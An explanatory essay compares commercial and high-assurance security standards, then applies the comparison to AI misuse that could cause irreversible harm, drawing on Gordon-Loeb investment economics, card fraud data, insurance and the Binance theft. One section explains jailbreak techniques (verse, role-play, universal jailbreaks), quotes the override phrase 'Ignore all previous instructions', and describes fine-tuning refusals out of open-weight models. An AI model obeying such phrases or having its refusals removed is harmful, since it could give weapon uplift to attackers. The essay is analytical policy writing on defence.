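# Accepting Security Failures When AI Misuse Could Be Irreversible

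## Two standards of security, and the question of which one fits AI misuse

Computer security protects computers, and the information on them, from people who would steal, alter or destroy them. Most practitioners expect occasional failures. A bank or a retailer buys protection until further protection would cost more than the losses it would prevent. It assumes that some attackers will still get through, and keeps backups and investigators ready. This approach is called commercial security, and the risk it leaves is called residual risk.

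A smaller body of work, much of it military, has aimed for a stricter standard. Its practitioners want assurance, which is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement, backed by evidence that others can examine. The most demanding want a high-assurance guarantee, which is evidence, given before anyone uses the system, that a certain failure cannot happen or will be rarer than some very low stated rate.

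Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide which standard applies to them. Their models can answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, and developers try to stop the models from helping anyone build a weapon, but these safeguards sometimes fail. The commercial standard seems adequate when a failure produces an offensive joke, but people disagree about whether it is adequate when a failure could lead to an engineered epidemic.

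### Finding flaws and ruling them out

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner meant to prevent. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses the buffer overrun as its example. A programmer sets aside memory for 100 numbers but forgets to check how many arrive. In an older language such as C, the 101st number overwrites whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who chooses that number well can take control of the machine. Ordinary professional code has about 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines, and any of them might be a vulnerability.

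A breach occurs when an attacker uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorized access. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The software's maker writes the patch, and users have to install it. Security people call a vulnerability a "zero-day" when an attacker finds it first, because the defenders have had zero days to prepare.

Early computer security consisted largely of looking for flaws and removing them, a practice known as "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) describes the task as, in most cases, unending. The trouble is partly logical. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, considered the "tiger teams" that the government set to break into its own computers. If a team gets in and engineers fix what it found, nobody knows whether other flaws remain. If a team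 fails to get in, nobody knows that either; perhaps a better team would have managed it. (At the time no known tiger team had failed.)

The alternative is to show in advance that a system has no flaws of a given kind. Programmers do this for buffer overruns when they write in a memory-safe language such as Python or Rust, which does not let ordinary code write outside the memory set aside for it. The program may still have other kinds of flaws, such as accepting a four-letter password, and its operator may still take a bribe.

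### Verified systems and patched ones

The US military tried to get the stronger kind of evidence for whole operating systems. During the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and by 1970 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to share machines that held secret files. A task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware concluded in 1970 that existing technology could not do this safely. Anderson's panel proposed a way forward two years later: gather the functions on which security depends into a small core, the security kernel, that experts could analyse completely. The Department of Defense followed in 1983 with a grading scheme known from its cover as the Orange Book. Its top grade, A1, demanded mathematical proof that a system's design obeyed a formal model of security. The proof stopped at the design. Checking the code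 itself was too slow, since, as MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report, trained specialists on one project verified between two and six lines a day. Few customers wanted the results. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than thirty copies. The computer maker DEC built a kernel that it believed could earn the grade, tested it successfully with outside users, and cancelled it in 1990 for want of a market. Of the 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998 tabulated by Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, four were at A1. (Lipner was the DEC manager who made the decision to cancel.)

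Commercial software took the opposite approach. An A1 evaluation could take years, so verified products were expensive and out of date by the time they reached the market, and buyers chose newer, cheaper, less secure ones. They protected these with layers of firewalls, antivirus programs, patches, and logs for working out afterwards what had happened. Butler Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, defended this general approach by arguing that security outside computing depends more on police than on locks, and Odlyzko, in *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security*, likened such protection to speed bumps. Lipner adds that by the late 1990s, officially evaluated products were faring no better under attack than others. But most of the products in Lipner's table had passed at the lower grades, which required security features and documents but no mathematical proof, so the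 finding is limited evidence about A1 systems. The commercial failure of those systems is also poor evidence of how well they would have withstood attack.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

The kind of AI model at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer has adjusted through training until the model produces useful answers. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, change filters quickly and close accounts. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its use or recall it.

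Safeguards are measures that stop or catch misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs called classifiers that scan a model's inputs and outputs, ban accounts, and check the identity of people who request access to sensitive abilities. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help despite these safeguards. Some jailbreaks are simple, such as putting the forbidden request into verse or asking the model to play a character who would comply (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). According to Williams-King and colleagues, the sentence "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the standing instructions given to OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024. A universal jailbreak works for almost any request, which makes it far more useful to someone with a long project and many questions.

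A jailbreak and its repair only partly resemble a software vulnerability and its patch. An engineer who learns of a buffer overrun can find the faulty line and correct it, but a tester who finds a successful jailbreak often cannot tell why it worked or which other phrasings would work too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes this difficulty in an account by Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI products to test them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) goes further and describes AI systems as often containing bugs that nobody can patch. Developers can instead retrain the model, or train a classifier to recognise the attack and its close variants.

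Developers cannot rely on fast detection and repair for open-weight models, because they cannot change the copies other people already have. Whoever runs the model can leave out the filters and, with some further training, remove most of its tendency to refuse while losing little of its ability. Rescorla notes that uncensored versions of popular models are already easy to find, and that a later discovery may defeat protections that looked sound at release. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted ones, so a determined attacker loses some quality by using them.

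None of this matters much unless the model provides uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using an AI system. Rescorla breaks the issue down into how much a lack of knowledge holds weapon-makers back and how much of that knowledge a model can supply. In one experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon using only published literature. Nuclear material is much harder to get than a design, so a chatbot that explains bomb physics adds little. For biological and chemical weapons, many of the starting materials are easier to get and the laboratory work is the hard part, so good advice might add more.

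Partly for that reason, biology dominates the discussion of catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass deaths or comparable damage. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks bioweapons as the greatest concern because pathogens copy themselves and can spread before anyone notices. It rates cyberattacks as much less likely to threaten humanity unless they open the way to another weapon.

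### The case for constant repair, and the case against

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a paper by Microsoft's red team, argues for treating AI like other software. Any system will yield to an attacker with enough resources, so the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Theorists can state this limitation exactly for language models: if a model has any chance above zero of producing some output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. Training makes such prompts harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. The red team therefore recommends that developers go through repeated rounds of attack and repair, with regulation to raise the attacker's costs further. It expects prompt injections, which are hostile instructions slipped into the text a model reads, to become like buffer overflows (also called overruns). Those still exist, but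 layers of defence now mostly contain them.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block a whole family after seeing a handful of examples, rather than try to build a model that resists every jailbreak. This suggests that safeguards can fail sometimes and still be good enough if someone is always repairing them.

The objection to applying the commercial standard to AI misuse is that failures of commercial security were tolerable. Lampson argued that computer security was weak because it had done little damage, so people had no reason to pay for better. Lampson conceded that in national security the stakes are higher and there are no police or courts to punish the attacker. Williams-King and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue that attackers will keep getting around patches for jailbreaks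 because a new attack takes far less effort than a new defence. Where a failure could be catastrophic, they want strict or probabilistic guarantees from formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind the old A1 grade and its successors.

Peng and colleagues concede much of this. They write that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single output can directly cause substantial harm, and that it suits cases where each failure is minor, because the developer then has time to act before the damage accumulates.

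Both camps cite the history of the buffer overrun but draw opposite lessons from it. Microsoft's red team considers it a success because defenders have largely contained the problem. Williams-King and colleagues point out that memory errors of this family still make up about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported each year, and that the lasting fix is to use a language that rules them out or to verify the code. Both accounts can be true, because a flaw can remain common while defences keep most attackers from profiting from it. That is a good result for a business, but it is less reassuring if a single successful attack could cause irreversible harm.

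The mathematical results are ambiguous in the same way. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) cites Vassilev's proof that some attack will get past any fixed set of guardrails. The paper's own model lets the defender keep updating, but if new kinds of attack keep appearing, a developer may eventually block each one without ever reaching a date when all of them are blocked. Readers could take this to mean that demanding perfection is pointless, or focus on the fact that some attack may still work on any given day.

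Both positions have weaknesses. Making attacks too expensive works best against thieves, who give up when a burglary costs more than the loot is worth. A group that wants mass death will not give up for that reason, but its money and skill are still finite, so requiring more of either will exclude some groups. Those who demand a guarantee must specify what is to be guaranteed. The designers of security kernels could write down a rule such as "a user cleared for secret files may not read top-secret ones". It is much harder to define "gives no useful help towards a weapon" precisely enough to prove that a system meets it, or to set a numerical limit on failures. A guarantee for one company's hosted model also would not bind anyone using an open-weight model. Rescorla concludes that defences against AI-assisted weapons will have to be largely physical, such as controls on ingredients and checks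 on orders for dangerous biological material.

### Two questions

Much of the disagreement comes from arguing about two questions at once, the first being which AI harms are recoverable. A harm is recoverable if the victim or society can be restored, or can compensate for it and carry on, without an unbearable burden. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can revive the dead or make a leaked secret secret again. A harm is irreversible if no later action can undo it, whatever its size, so a single death is irreversible, while a very large fraud may not be. Misuse is catastrophic when its harm is both irreversible and enormous.

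Knowing how much AI misuse is irreversible does not settle what standard of protection irreversible harms call for. A person may think that most misuse is recoverable and still want something close to proof of security for the small remainder. Others may be content with imperfect safeguards on the model even though they accept that a deliberate epidemic could never be undone, reasoning that many steps separate a jailbreak from an outbreak and that someone else can intervene along the way. The strength of that argument depends on the weapon. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that society has room to act if the process takes weeks and needs inputs others can see, but has only much uglier options if a small group could carry it out quickly with ordinary resources. Its author thinks physical chokepoints still matter in near-term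 scenarios, but is less sure about the distant future.

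## How businesses decide how much security failure to accept

A business that follows the commercial standard has to estimate how much loss extra protection would prevent. It uses the expected loss, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by its cost. A 5 per cent chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The usual starting point for deciding how much to spend on reducing that loss is a model by two University of Maryland researchers, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They describe an asset, such as a customer list, by three numbers: the probability that someone attacks it, the probability *v* that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further protection, and the money the firm then loses. Multiplying the first and the third gives *L*, the potential loss, so the expected loss is *v* × *L*.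 Spending *z* dollars on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to some smaller number *S*. The firm's net gain is then

(*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

and the firm should keep raising *z* until the last dollar cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The best level of spending depends on how fast *S* falls as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces *S* by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring *S* arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero. They analyse two families of curves with these properties. The first is *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1)^*b*, where *a* and *b* measure how effective the spending is and *b* is at least 1. The second is *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1). For both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss, and it is usually well below that. For the first family, the ceiling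 is 25 per cent when *b* is 1.

Gordon and Loeb proved this bound only for these two families and left open whether it holds for every curve that satisfies their assumptions. They also assumed that new security has no fixed costs. That assumption suits a firm adding a few hours of staff time to existing defences, but it fits less well when a firm rewrites its software in a memory-safe language, which costs a great deal before it removes any class of flaw.

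In the second family, a firm may do best to leave its most exposed assets unprotected. With a potential loss of $400,000 and *a* = 0.00001, Gordon and Loeb calculate that the firm should spend nothing on protecting an asset if an attack on it has more than about a 70 per cent chance of success, because protection would then cost more than it saves.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack is certain, it has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and the first kind of curve applies with *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach to 25 per cent. Halving it again takes another $200,000, and the halving after that takes $400,000. The best level of spending works out as

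*z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1)/*a*

If a breach would cost $10 million, *vaL* is 50 and its square root is about 7.07, so the firm spends about $607,000 and accepts a 7.1 per cent chance of a breach. Spending another $100,000 would cut the chance to 6.2 per cent but reduce the expected loss by only about $88,000.

If a breach would cost $10 billion, the firm spends about $22.3 million and the chance of a breach falls to 0.22 per cent. A breach is about 32 times less likely than in the $10 million case but a thousand times more costly, so the remaining expected loss rises from $0.71 million to $22.4 million. On this curve, a firm that responds correctly to higher stakes is still left with a larger expected loss.

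The result depends heavily on the curve. With the same starting values, the second family gives very different answers for the larger loss.

| Curve | Loss from a breach | Best spending | Remaining chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*/(*az* + 1) | $10 million | $607,000 | 7.1% | $0.71 million |
| *v*/(*az* + 1) | $10 billion | $22.3 million | 0.22% | $22.4 million |
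| *v*^(*az* + 1) | $10 million | $512,000 | 1.4% | $0.14 million |
| *v*^(*az* + 1) | $10 billion | $1.5 million | 0.0014% | $0.14 million |

Reducing the chance of a breach to one in a million would cost about $50 billion on the first curve, five times the loss it was meant to prevent, and about $1.9 million on the second. Whether near-certain protection is worth the money therefore depends on how quickly protection improves with spending. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for estimating even the starting probabilities.

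### Losses too large for the model

A $10 billion loss would bankrupt most companies, and Gordon and Loeb did not mean their model for such cases. They assume the loss stays below some very large limit and write that the model "is not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other situations where a loss could be catastrophic.

Gordon and Loeb's reason is that the calculation treats the firm as risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about averages. A risk-neutral firm values a sure gain of $50,000 the same as a coin toss that either wins $200,000 or loses $100,000. They think this assumption is reasonable for most security decisions, where a firm can absorb a bad result. They consider it unrealistic for a catastrophic loss, because people would rather pay the expected loss for certain than risk the disaster. A firm that dislikes risk should spend more than the model recommends,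 but how much more depends on how strongly it dislikes risk, which they did not model.

They also hold the attacker's behaviour fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead models an attacker who chooses how much effort to invest. In that model, even a risk-neutral defender may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss, so the 37 per cent ceiling no longer holds. But the attacker still weighs costs against gains, which a group intent on mass killing may not do.

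### Card fraud as a running cost

The payment card industry accepts security failure on a very large scale. Worldwide fraud losses came to $33.41 billion in 2024, or 6.43 cents for every $100 of card volume, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) in the Nilson Report, a trade publication. It forecasts that the rate will fall slightly by 2034 while total losses rise to $48.5 billion. British losses have changed little, from £620.6 million in 2019 to £592.5 million in 2024 and £594.9 million in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

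Regulators accept some of this fraud to keep payments convenient. European rules require strong customer authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the customer's phone, but exempt some payments, including many contactless ones. As a result, only 40 per cent of electronic card payments went through the check in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Card payments that did go through it had lower fraud rates. When the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require the check, the fraud rate was about seventeen times the rate for domestic payments. Regulators could probably reduce fraud further by requiring the check every time, but shoppers would then have to prove their identity twice even for small purchases.

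The accepted level of fraud also varies widely between countries. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, calculates that fraud on American debit cards used in person cost 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023 on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The equivalent for all cards was 1.0 cents in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. These are all rich economies that use chip cards, so a gap of up to twentyfold suggests that existing technology would allow a much lower American rate.

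The people who choose the level of security do not bear all the losses. In Europe in 2024, customers bore 38 per cent of fraud losses on cards and about 85 per cent on credit transfers, which are payments sent directly from one bank account to another. Customers' share of card fraud losses ranged from 12 per cent in some countries to more than 87 per cent in others. In the United States, in-person fraud on networks like Visa and Mastercard fell between 2021 and 2023, but cardholders' losses from it rose.

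### Odlyzko's defence of muddling through

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has made the fullest case that accepting some security failures works for businesses. *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (Odlyzko, 2010) asks why none of the giant computer disasters that experts had predicted for decades had happened. Odlyzko argues that computers are tied to the physical world, whose laws, institutions and personal relationships make up for weak software. For example, businesses relied on faxed signatures for years, even though anyone could forge one. A signature usually arrived among phone calls, meetings and bank transfers that would expose a forgery, and one forged signature could seldom do serious harm.

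Criminals also make mistakes. A thief who breaks into a bank's computers still has to move the money, which usually takes accomplices, each of whom might blunder or leave a trace. Society can add other obstacles, such as paper records that let officials audit electronic votes.

Odlyzko made the argument more bluntly in the 2019 essay *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*, excerpted at length in *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) on the Fabius Maximus blog. Security experts, Odlyzko among them, had complained for years about accountants who would not pay for better protection. Odlyzko now concluded that the accountants had been right, because the problems had not been very serious. Hurricanes and the 2008 financial crash had done far more damage than hackers, and the worst computer failures had mostly come from ordinary bugs and operating mistakes. Odlyzko called muddling through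 "good enough", without claiming it was the best possible policy, in a passage quoted in *StickyTape and Cybersecurity* (2019) on the law blog barnoldlaw.

Odlyzko still expected a disaster, telling the magazine Communications of the ACM that there would surely be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" one day. He proposed that businesses protect themselves against everyday crime, while governments deal with massive attacks and prepare the country to recover from them. He also conceded that some companies had wrongly judged the risk of a massive data theft too small to justify strong security.

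Odlyzko's example of the fax signature matters more for AI misuse than the lack of past disasters. The argument applies if a successful jailbreak is like a forged signature, one step in a long process with other people checking along the way, but it applies poorly if the model's help removes the last serious obstacle. An engineered epidemic would also be the government's problem under Odlyzko's division of labour, so the argument gives little reason to let an AI company's ordinary security budget determine how well to guard against one.

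### Costs that fall on other people

One objection is that the accountants counted only their own companies' losses. An externality is a cost that one party imposes on others. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead private firms to spend less on security than would be best for society, even when each firm acts rationally.

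In the worked example, a breach would do $10 billion of damage, but the company responsible is worth only $10 million and would go bankrupt. On the first curve, it spends $607,000 on security, because $10 million is all it can lose. That leaves a 7.1 per cent chance of the breach and an expected loss of about $707 million across everyone affected. If the company were liable for the full $10 billion, it would spend $22.3 million and the expected loss would fall to $22.4 million. Spending less than $22 million more would therefore reduce the expected loss by about $685 million, but the company has no financial reason to spend the extra money.

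Customers cannot easily correct a firm's underspending on security by shopping around. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, clients cannot see how much a firm spends on its defences, and firms spend too little. In the model, a regulator can fix this by setting a minimum level of security or by making firms bear more of the cost when their clients suffer an attack.

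### How much a calm record proves

The other objection is that a long period without a giant computer disaster is good evidence against frequent disasters but weak evidence against rare ones. About fifty years passed between the Ware task force's warning to the US military in 1970 and Odlyzko's 2019 essay. If the chance of such a disaster had been 20 per cent a year, the chance of getting through that period without one would have been about one in 70,000. At 6 per cent a year, it would have been about one in twenty. These figures assume that the yearly chance stayed the same throughout.

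The security expert Bruce Schneier recommended Odlyzko's essay in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019) and accepted much of its account of the past. But he expected things to change as computers gain control of physical objects, when security becomes "a matter of life and death, and not just a matter of data."

In *A Rubicon*, an essay written before Odlyzko's, Dan Geer gives a reason why the average day is a poor guide to the worst one. Modern services depend on the same networks and software, often without their operators knowing it, so a single fault can bring down many of them at once. Such systems tend to have "heavy tails", meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total damage. Geer expects most days to keep improving while some turn out worse than any before. An accountant reviewing several good decades could easily miss that danger.

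Odlyzko may have been right about the period the essay covers, but the objections show that the rarity of serious failures in that period is a poor basis for predicting how often a new technology, with different users and different possible harms, will fail badly.

### What has to be true for a failure budget to work

Card fraud is easy to budget for because it is common and each theft is small. For example, a bank with a million cards, each with a 1 per cent chance every year of a $500 fraud, can expect about 10,000 frauds a year, costing $5 million. If the frauds are independent, so that one does not make another more likely, the total will usually fall within 2 per cent of that figure, and the bank can budget $5 million for the next year.

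Now suppose that the same flaw affects every card, and each year there is a 1% chance that thieves find it and use it on all million cards at once. The expected loss is still $5 million a year, but in any given year the bank will lose either nothing or $500 million. A single asset with a one-in-2,000 chance each year of a $10 billion loss also has an expected loss of $5 million a year. A business can budget for that average only when the frauds are independent.

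Real attacks are partly correlated. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that attacks come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new vulnerability or when malware spreads between systems. They modify the Gordon-Loeb model so that each attack temporarily raises the chance of more, and find that a firm does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by fixing a budget in advance. They still assume that the size of each loss is unrelated to the number of attacks under way. They admit this may be unrealistic, but keep the assumption partly because there is too little public data on losses to replace it.

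AI safeguards can fail in a correlated way because millions of people use copies of the same model behind the same classifiers. A universal jailbreak that works for one user will probably work for others until the developer blocks it. The number of conversations that went well before the jailbreak is a poor guide to what could happen during that time.

### Who could pay for a catastrophe

Even businesses that budget well for security failures need a way to cover unusually bad years, and many rely on insurers. Johansmeyer (2023), in *Is the Fear of Cyberwar Worse Than Cyberwar Itself?*, interviewed ten cyber insurance executives and found that insurers had become good at handling isolated breaches and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Insurance works well for these incidents because most of the damage is financial and reversible, and a payout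 speeds up repairs.

Insurers worry much more about a single event that hits many customers at once. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, says private industry cannot bear the cost of a cyberwar. Johansmeyer thinks this fear is exaggerated, because insured losses from natural disasters reached $120 billion in 2022, nearly ten times the cyber insurance industry's annual premiums. Johansmeyer may be right about cyberwar, but the argument relies on the damage being limited and mostly reversible, and the damage from a deliberate epidemic would be neither.

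Some insurers have also become wary of covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but could not afford an AI mistake that produced thousands of claims at once. Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to cover losses caused by faulty chatbots. These decisions concern ordinary commercial errors and reveal little about what insurers think of AI-assisted weapons, but they show that some insurers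 hesitate to cover correlated losses far smaller than those from a catastrophe.

Governments dealt with a similar problem when they introduced nuclear power. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires reactor operators to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further costs. Japan instead made operators liable without limit, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's operator, Tepco, could not pay all the claims. The government had to finance the compensation and take control of the company.

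In both countries the public bears the worst of the risk. A legal cap on liability also weakens the operator's incentive to prevent an accident, just as bankruptcy does for the $10 million company facing a $10 billion breach. Nuclear regulators make up for this with licences and inspections, and they do not let an operator run a reactor merely because further safety measures would cost it more than they would save.

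## What recovery from a breach can and cannot restore

A business that budgets for breaches assumes it can recover from them. Its staff find the intrusion, contain it, restore data from backups, replace stolen passwords, repay the victims and fix the flaw. Some losses remain even after they have done all of this.

### One theft, from detection to repair

Late on 29 October 2026, thieves began moving cryptocurrency out of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026) reports that they took about $6.3 billion, most of it in around 20 minutes. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit.

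Detection lets the other recovery steps begin but restores nothing by itself. Its value depends on how fast the damage is growing. If a spy is copying files over several months, finding the intruder early can keep most of them from being copied, but a 20-minute theft leaves very little time. The Binance thieves also made detection harder. One of the company's chief executives said the attack involved a compromised laptop and malware designed to delete evidence of its own activity.

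Containment stops the damage from growing. Binance froze withdrawals while it investigated, and other cryptocurrency platforms froze stolen tokens that reached them. By 12 November they had frozen $2.7 billion, about 43 per cent of the total, and the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). Later that month the department started proceedings to recover more than $1 billion (Casiano, 2026, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*). Containment can therefore lead to restitution, but only for money that has been frozen.

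Backups restore data and the services that depend on it. A ransomware victim with clean copies can wipe its machines, reload them, and lose only the work done since the last copy. Backups help much less after a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. They can restore the exchange's own records, but they cannot reverse a transfer on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns a cryptocurrency, because no single company controls that ledger.

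An intruder who has copied a password or cryptographic key can keep using it until the victim cancels it and issues a new one. Replacing these credentials locks the intruder out and restores the victim's control, but it does not return money that has already moved or erase the intruder's copies of files.

Repayment restores the victims' finances by moving the loss to someone else. By 1 November Binance had spent about $6 billion of its own money on replacement tokens, which covered 95 per cent of what the thieves took, and customers could withdraw bitcoin again. The stolen tokens were worth about 4 per cent of the $162.8 billion that Binance held for customers, according to its 2025 annual report. Few companies could have covered a loss ten times as large. Some customers left despite the repayment. After withdrawals resumed, customers withdrew $3.6 billion more than they deposited, according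 to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026).

Fixing the flaw protects future customers but does not restore what earlier customers lost. The fix is also harder when the attackers got in through an employee's laptop, because there may be no faulty code to correct.

### Why losses have stayed manageable

Binance was operating again within days of what may be the largest financial robbery ever. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) argues that society has coped just as well with attacks that hit many victims at once. The paper lists 24 such "cyber catastrophes" from 1998 to 2024, each of which cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The average cost was $14.8 billion.

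The two most expensive events were email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, which cost about $73 billion each, and 82 per cent of all the losses came before 2005. No event since 2009 has reached the average cost. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian tax software to at least 65 countries in 2017, came closest at $13 billion. By comparison, natural disasters cost about $320 billion in 2024 alone.

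In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, an article for War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer (2024) argues that people can undo most digital damage quickly. The article compares two power cuts. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, because it had destroyed more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers, which crews had to replace one at a time. Physical damage matters much more than geographical reach. The WannaCry ransomware infected computers in about 150 countries in 2017 and cost about $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mostly hit Florida and the Carolinas and cost about $100 billion.

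Attacks that do lasting damage to energy supplies also seem to be rare. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, reviewed 873 state-linked incidents from 2005 to 2023 and found only eight in which attackers sabotaged energy infrastructure or destroyed its data, and none of the eight caused lasting disruption.

The explanation is convincing for damage to data and software, but not for attacks that destroy machinery. Repairing a burnt-out transformer takes the same crews and spare parts whether a storm or a hacker ruined it. So the upper limit on losses that Johansmeyer sees in the record may rise as computers control more physical equipment.

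### How far to trust the figures

Johansmeyer acknowledges that the estimates are rough. The 93 figures come from 20 sources, and those covering the most events are popular lists of the worst computer viruses, many of which probably copied one another. The only available estimate for the Chernobyl virus of 1998 ranged from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer settled on $1 billion and concedes that this could fairly be called "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

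| Event | Year | Range of estimates at the time | Johansmeyer's choice | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $30–37.1 billion | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $4–38.5 billion | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $9–19.8 billion | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $7.7–15 billion | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $3–57 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
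| MOVEit | 2023 | $1–15.8 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

SoBig, MyDoom and Klez make up just over half of the total. For all three, Johansmeyer chose a figure at or near the top of the range, largely because it agreed with an estimate from Mi2g, a security firm that critics had accused of spreading fear.

The totals are also inconsistent. Johansmeyer sorts the events into four categories whose losses add up to about $378 billion, but the individual events add up to about $356 billion, the total used for the $14.8 billion average. The gap is about 6 per cent in each of the three large categories. The cause may be an error in the inflation adjustment, since two extra years of inflation at 3 per cent, the rate in Johansmeyer's earlier work, would produce a gap of that size. A 6 per cent error matters little here because some of the individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of two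 or more.

Johansmeyer argues that exaggerated loss figures would only strengthen the case, because security firms and publishers had reasons to inflate their numbers and the true losses were probably smaller. This reasonably supports the claim that society can absorb such losses, but it does little to support the claim that they have fallen, because the huge early figures are the most likely to be inflated.

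The finding that no recent event reached the average also depends on judgement. The highest estimate of losses from MOVEit, a mass theft of data through a flaw in a file-transfer program, would have put it above the average. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer says that the large estimates wrongly assume a standard cost for each exposed record. On that assumption, the reinsurer Wilton Re would have lost about $200 million, nearly 80 per cent of its 2023 premiums, yet it announced no such loss. Insurance executives told Johansmeyer that $1 billion was a more realistic total for MOVEit.

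The list leaves out attacks on a single victim, however expensive. The Binance theft would not qualify, although it was larger than every event on the list since 2009 except NotPetya.

In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Martin Eling, a professor of insurance, cites an estimate of $8 billion for WannaCry, twice Johansmeyer's figure. But he distrusts past losses as a guide because attackers change their methods and victims hide what happened, so he and two colleagues modelled six imagined disasters, tracing how a shutdown in one industry would reduce output in others. The worst was an attack on American hospitals, which would cost between $6.2 billion and $62.1 billion, depending largely on how quickly they recovered. Even the higher figure is only 0.3 per cent of US economic output. Two different methods therefore suggest that a rich country could bear the economic cost of a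 major cyberattack. But both measure the harm in money, which leaves out some of the losses that matter most here.

### Secrets and stolen money

*Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) found that ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers exposed the health information of nearly 42 million patients between 2016 and 2021. A hospital can restore its records from a backup and give a patient a new account number, but it cannot make an exposed diagnosis private again. Johansmeyer's estimate that MOVEit cost companies only $1 billion may well be right, but it measures little of the harm to the people whose records were stolen.

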